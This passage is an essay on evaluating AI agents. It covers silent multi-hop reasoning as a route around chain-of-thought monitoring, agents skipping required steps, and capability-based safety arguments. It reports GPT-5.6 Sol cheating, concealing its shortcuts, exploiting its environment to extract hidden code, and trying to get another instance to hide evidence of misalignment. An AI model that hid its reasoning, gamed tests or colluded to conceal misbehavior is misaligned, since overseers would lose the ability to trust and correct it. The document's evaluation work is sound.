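Evaluators can test whether a model can reason silently by asking it two-hop questions and requiring an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. But a model can pass by associating the first entity with the answer, without linking the two facts. Treating that as silent reasoning would make written reasoning look less useful for monitoring than it is. Models succeeded much less often on SOCRATES, a dataset built to remove such associations, than on a similar dataset without safeguards.

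In the 2025 paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans controlled for shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking two-hop questions about them. Because the facts were invented, no earlier document could have linked the first entity to the answer.

Models that had learned two invented facts from separate documents could combine them only by writing out their reasoning. But when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact they already knew, models could combine them silently. That success is strong evidence of silent two-hop reasoning because a memorized association can't explain it.

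An evaluator who had tested only pairs of invented facts would have reached the opposite conclusion. A model may store facts from a short period of extra training differently from facts it has met in many contexts, which could make the newly trained facts harder to combine. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn about false failures as well as false successes. False failures are more dangerous for monitoring because they suggest that the model has to reveal its reasoning when it can reach the answer without doing so.

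These models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at this. One hint is that models which knew every part and had to answer immediately scored about 60% on OmanicBench's four-hop questions. But guessing among the four options would score 25%, and the options can give away a hop, so 60% is better treated as an upper limit on silent four-hop reasoning than as an estimate of it.

A cleaner test would remove the options and apply the same filters as SOCRATES. SOCRATES uses facts that models learned in ordinary training, so it avoids this kind of false failure.

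A model that combines facts silently still leaves a record of some steps. If an agent needs a fact it doesn't know, it has to search for it or open a file, and the log records that action whether or not the agent explains it. Silent reasoning is therefore a bigger problem for steps that rely on memory. Even when a model writes out a step, that doesn't prove it relied on the step, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found.

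A two-hop test measures only one ability that could help a model evade monitoring. In January, METR (2026) published early results from a more direct test, in which agents carry out side tasks while a monitor tries to catch them. This kind of test doesn't require guessing which kind of silent reasoning matters.

### "The agent follows the required procedure"

When a claim is about whether an agent follows a procedure, skipping a required step is a failure even if the agent could easily have taken it. METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, and the one that counts cheating as failure is the closest fit for such a claim. The same run can be evidence both that an agent is capable of something and that it doesn't follow rules.

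End-state grading is especially weak here, because many required steps rarely change the result. Suppose an agent must ask customers to confirm a refund before paying it, and 98% of them would say yes. An agent that never asks will reach the right end state 98% of the time. In a test with 50 randomly chosen customers, it has about a 36% chance of a perfect score.

An evaluator can catch this kind of corrupt success by checking the log for the confirmation, or by including many customers who would refuse. Checking the log is usually better because it works for every customer. Including more customers who would refuse helps when the log is incomplete, or when an agent could write a confirmation message without waiting for the reply.

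The evaluator should take the list of required steps from the agent's instructions, not from the route the task's author had in mind. Otherwise, an agent that takes a valid alternative route will seem disobedient.

A lack of visible violations is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehavior. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behavior, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A drop in detected shortcuts could therefore mean that agents take fewer shortcuts or that reviewers catch a smaller share of them. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could plant known violations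 in a sample of logs and measure how many of them the reviewers find.

### Safety arguments that rest on limited capability

Many safety arguments conclude that risk is low based on evidence that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm without detection. It also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

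METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

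If a safety argument relies mostly on a model's limited capability, errors in measuring that capability matter a great deal. Inflated scores can cause a false alarm. A reader who took 270 hours as GPT-5.6 Sol's true time horizon could conclude that the model can handle projects lasting weeks, and a developer might needlessly delay a release or add burdensome restrictions. Repeated false alarms could also make people less willing to act on a real one.

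Scoring every shortcut run as a failure can understate a model's ability, which is a more dangerous error than overstating it. A developer could mark 20 shortcut runs as failures, report a low score and conclude that the model lacks an ability, when it could have done many of those tasks without the shortcut. There may be good reasons for strict scoring, but the score isn't an upper limit on what the model can do.

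An exploit can also be evidence of a relevant ability. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code, the run was poor evidence that it could do the assigned programming task, but good evidence that it could find and use a weakness in its environment. That ability matters if the safety argument depends on monitoring and access controls to contain the model. Looking up a published answer shows much less, because a real target may have no published answer. An evaluator should therefore record what the agent had to do to carry out the shortcut before removing the run from the score.

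Even without shortcuts, evaluators struggle to establish what models can't do. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success.

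An evaluator needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its capabilities. A shortcut can make a hard task useless for this purpose, because the model may pass without showing whether it could do the difficult part. Fixing the task makes it usable again, so the evaluator doesn't have to write a new one. This matters more as models improve and fewer tasks are too hard for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

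Small errors matter most near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Counting some successes as failures could be enough to keep a developer's estimate just below such a threshold.

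When a benchmark result supports a claim about capability or safety, it makes sense to report the score both with and without the shortcut runs, then rerun the flagged tasks with the shortcuts blocked. If there isn't time for reruns, the cautious choice is to use the higher score when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the lower one when arguing that it can do useful work reliably. The higher score may cause false alarms, but these are usually easier to correct than a mistaken claim of safety.

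### When the outcome is all a user needs

There is a good case for scoring agents only on their results. Someone who asks when Radiohead's singer was born wants the date, and an agent that finds it in one search serves them better than one that takes three. The same is true of an agent that fills in a spreadsheet with a short script instead of clicking through every cell. A score that penalized these shortcuts would reward slower work, and training on it could make agents less useful.

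Checking how an agent reached its answer also takes a lot of work and is prone to error, while the outcome of many tasks is much easier to verify. If a repaired program passes a thorough set of new tests, its owner may have little reason to care how the agent found the bug.

This argument is strongest when the test tasks are a fair sample of the agent's future work and the same shortcuts will be available. A model that solves 40% of tasks properly and half of the rest by a shortcut scores 70%. If the shortcut works equally often in deployment, 70% is the right prediction, whatever the benchmark was meant to measure. If the shortcut works on only 5% of the remaining tasks, for example because it relied on leaked answers, the success rate falls to 43%.

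The outcome check also has to cover everything the user cares about. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. Working code may still be hard to maintain, and a correct research answer may cite sources that don't support it. If the user has to defend the answer to someone else, the check should cover the sources too.

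Outcome scores are often the right basis for choosing an agent to do familiar, easily checked work. They are much weaker evidence of how an agent will handle unfamiliar tasks, where the old shortcuts may not work, or whether it will follow procedures that protect people other than the user. For example, a customer who receives the right refund may not mind that the agent skipped an identity check, but the check protects other customers from impostors who try to use their accounts.
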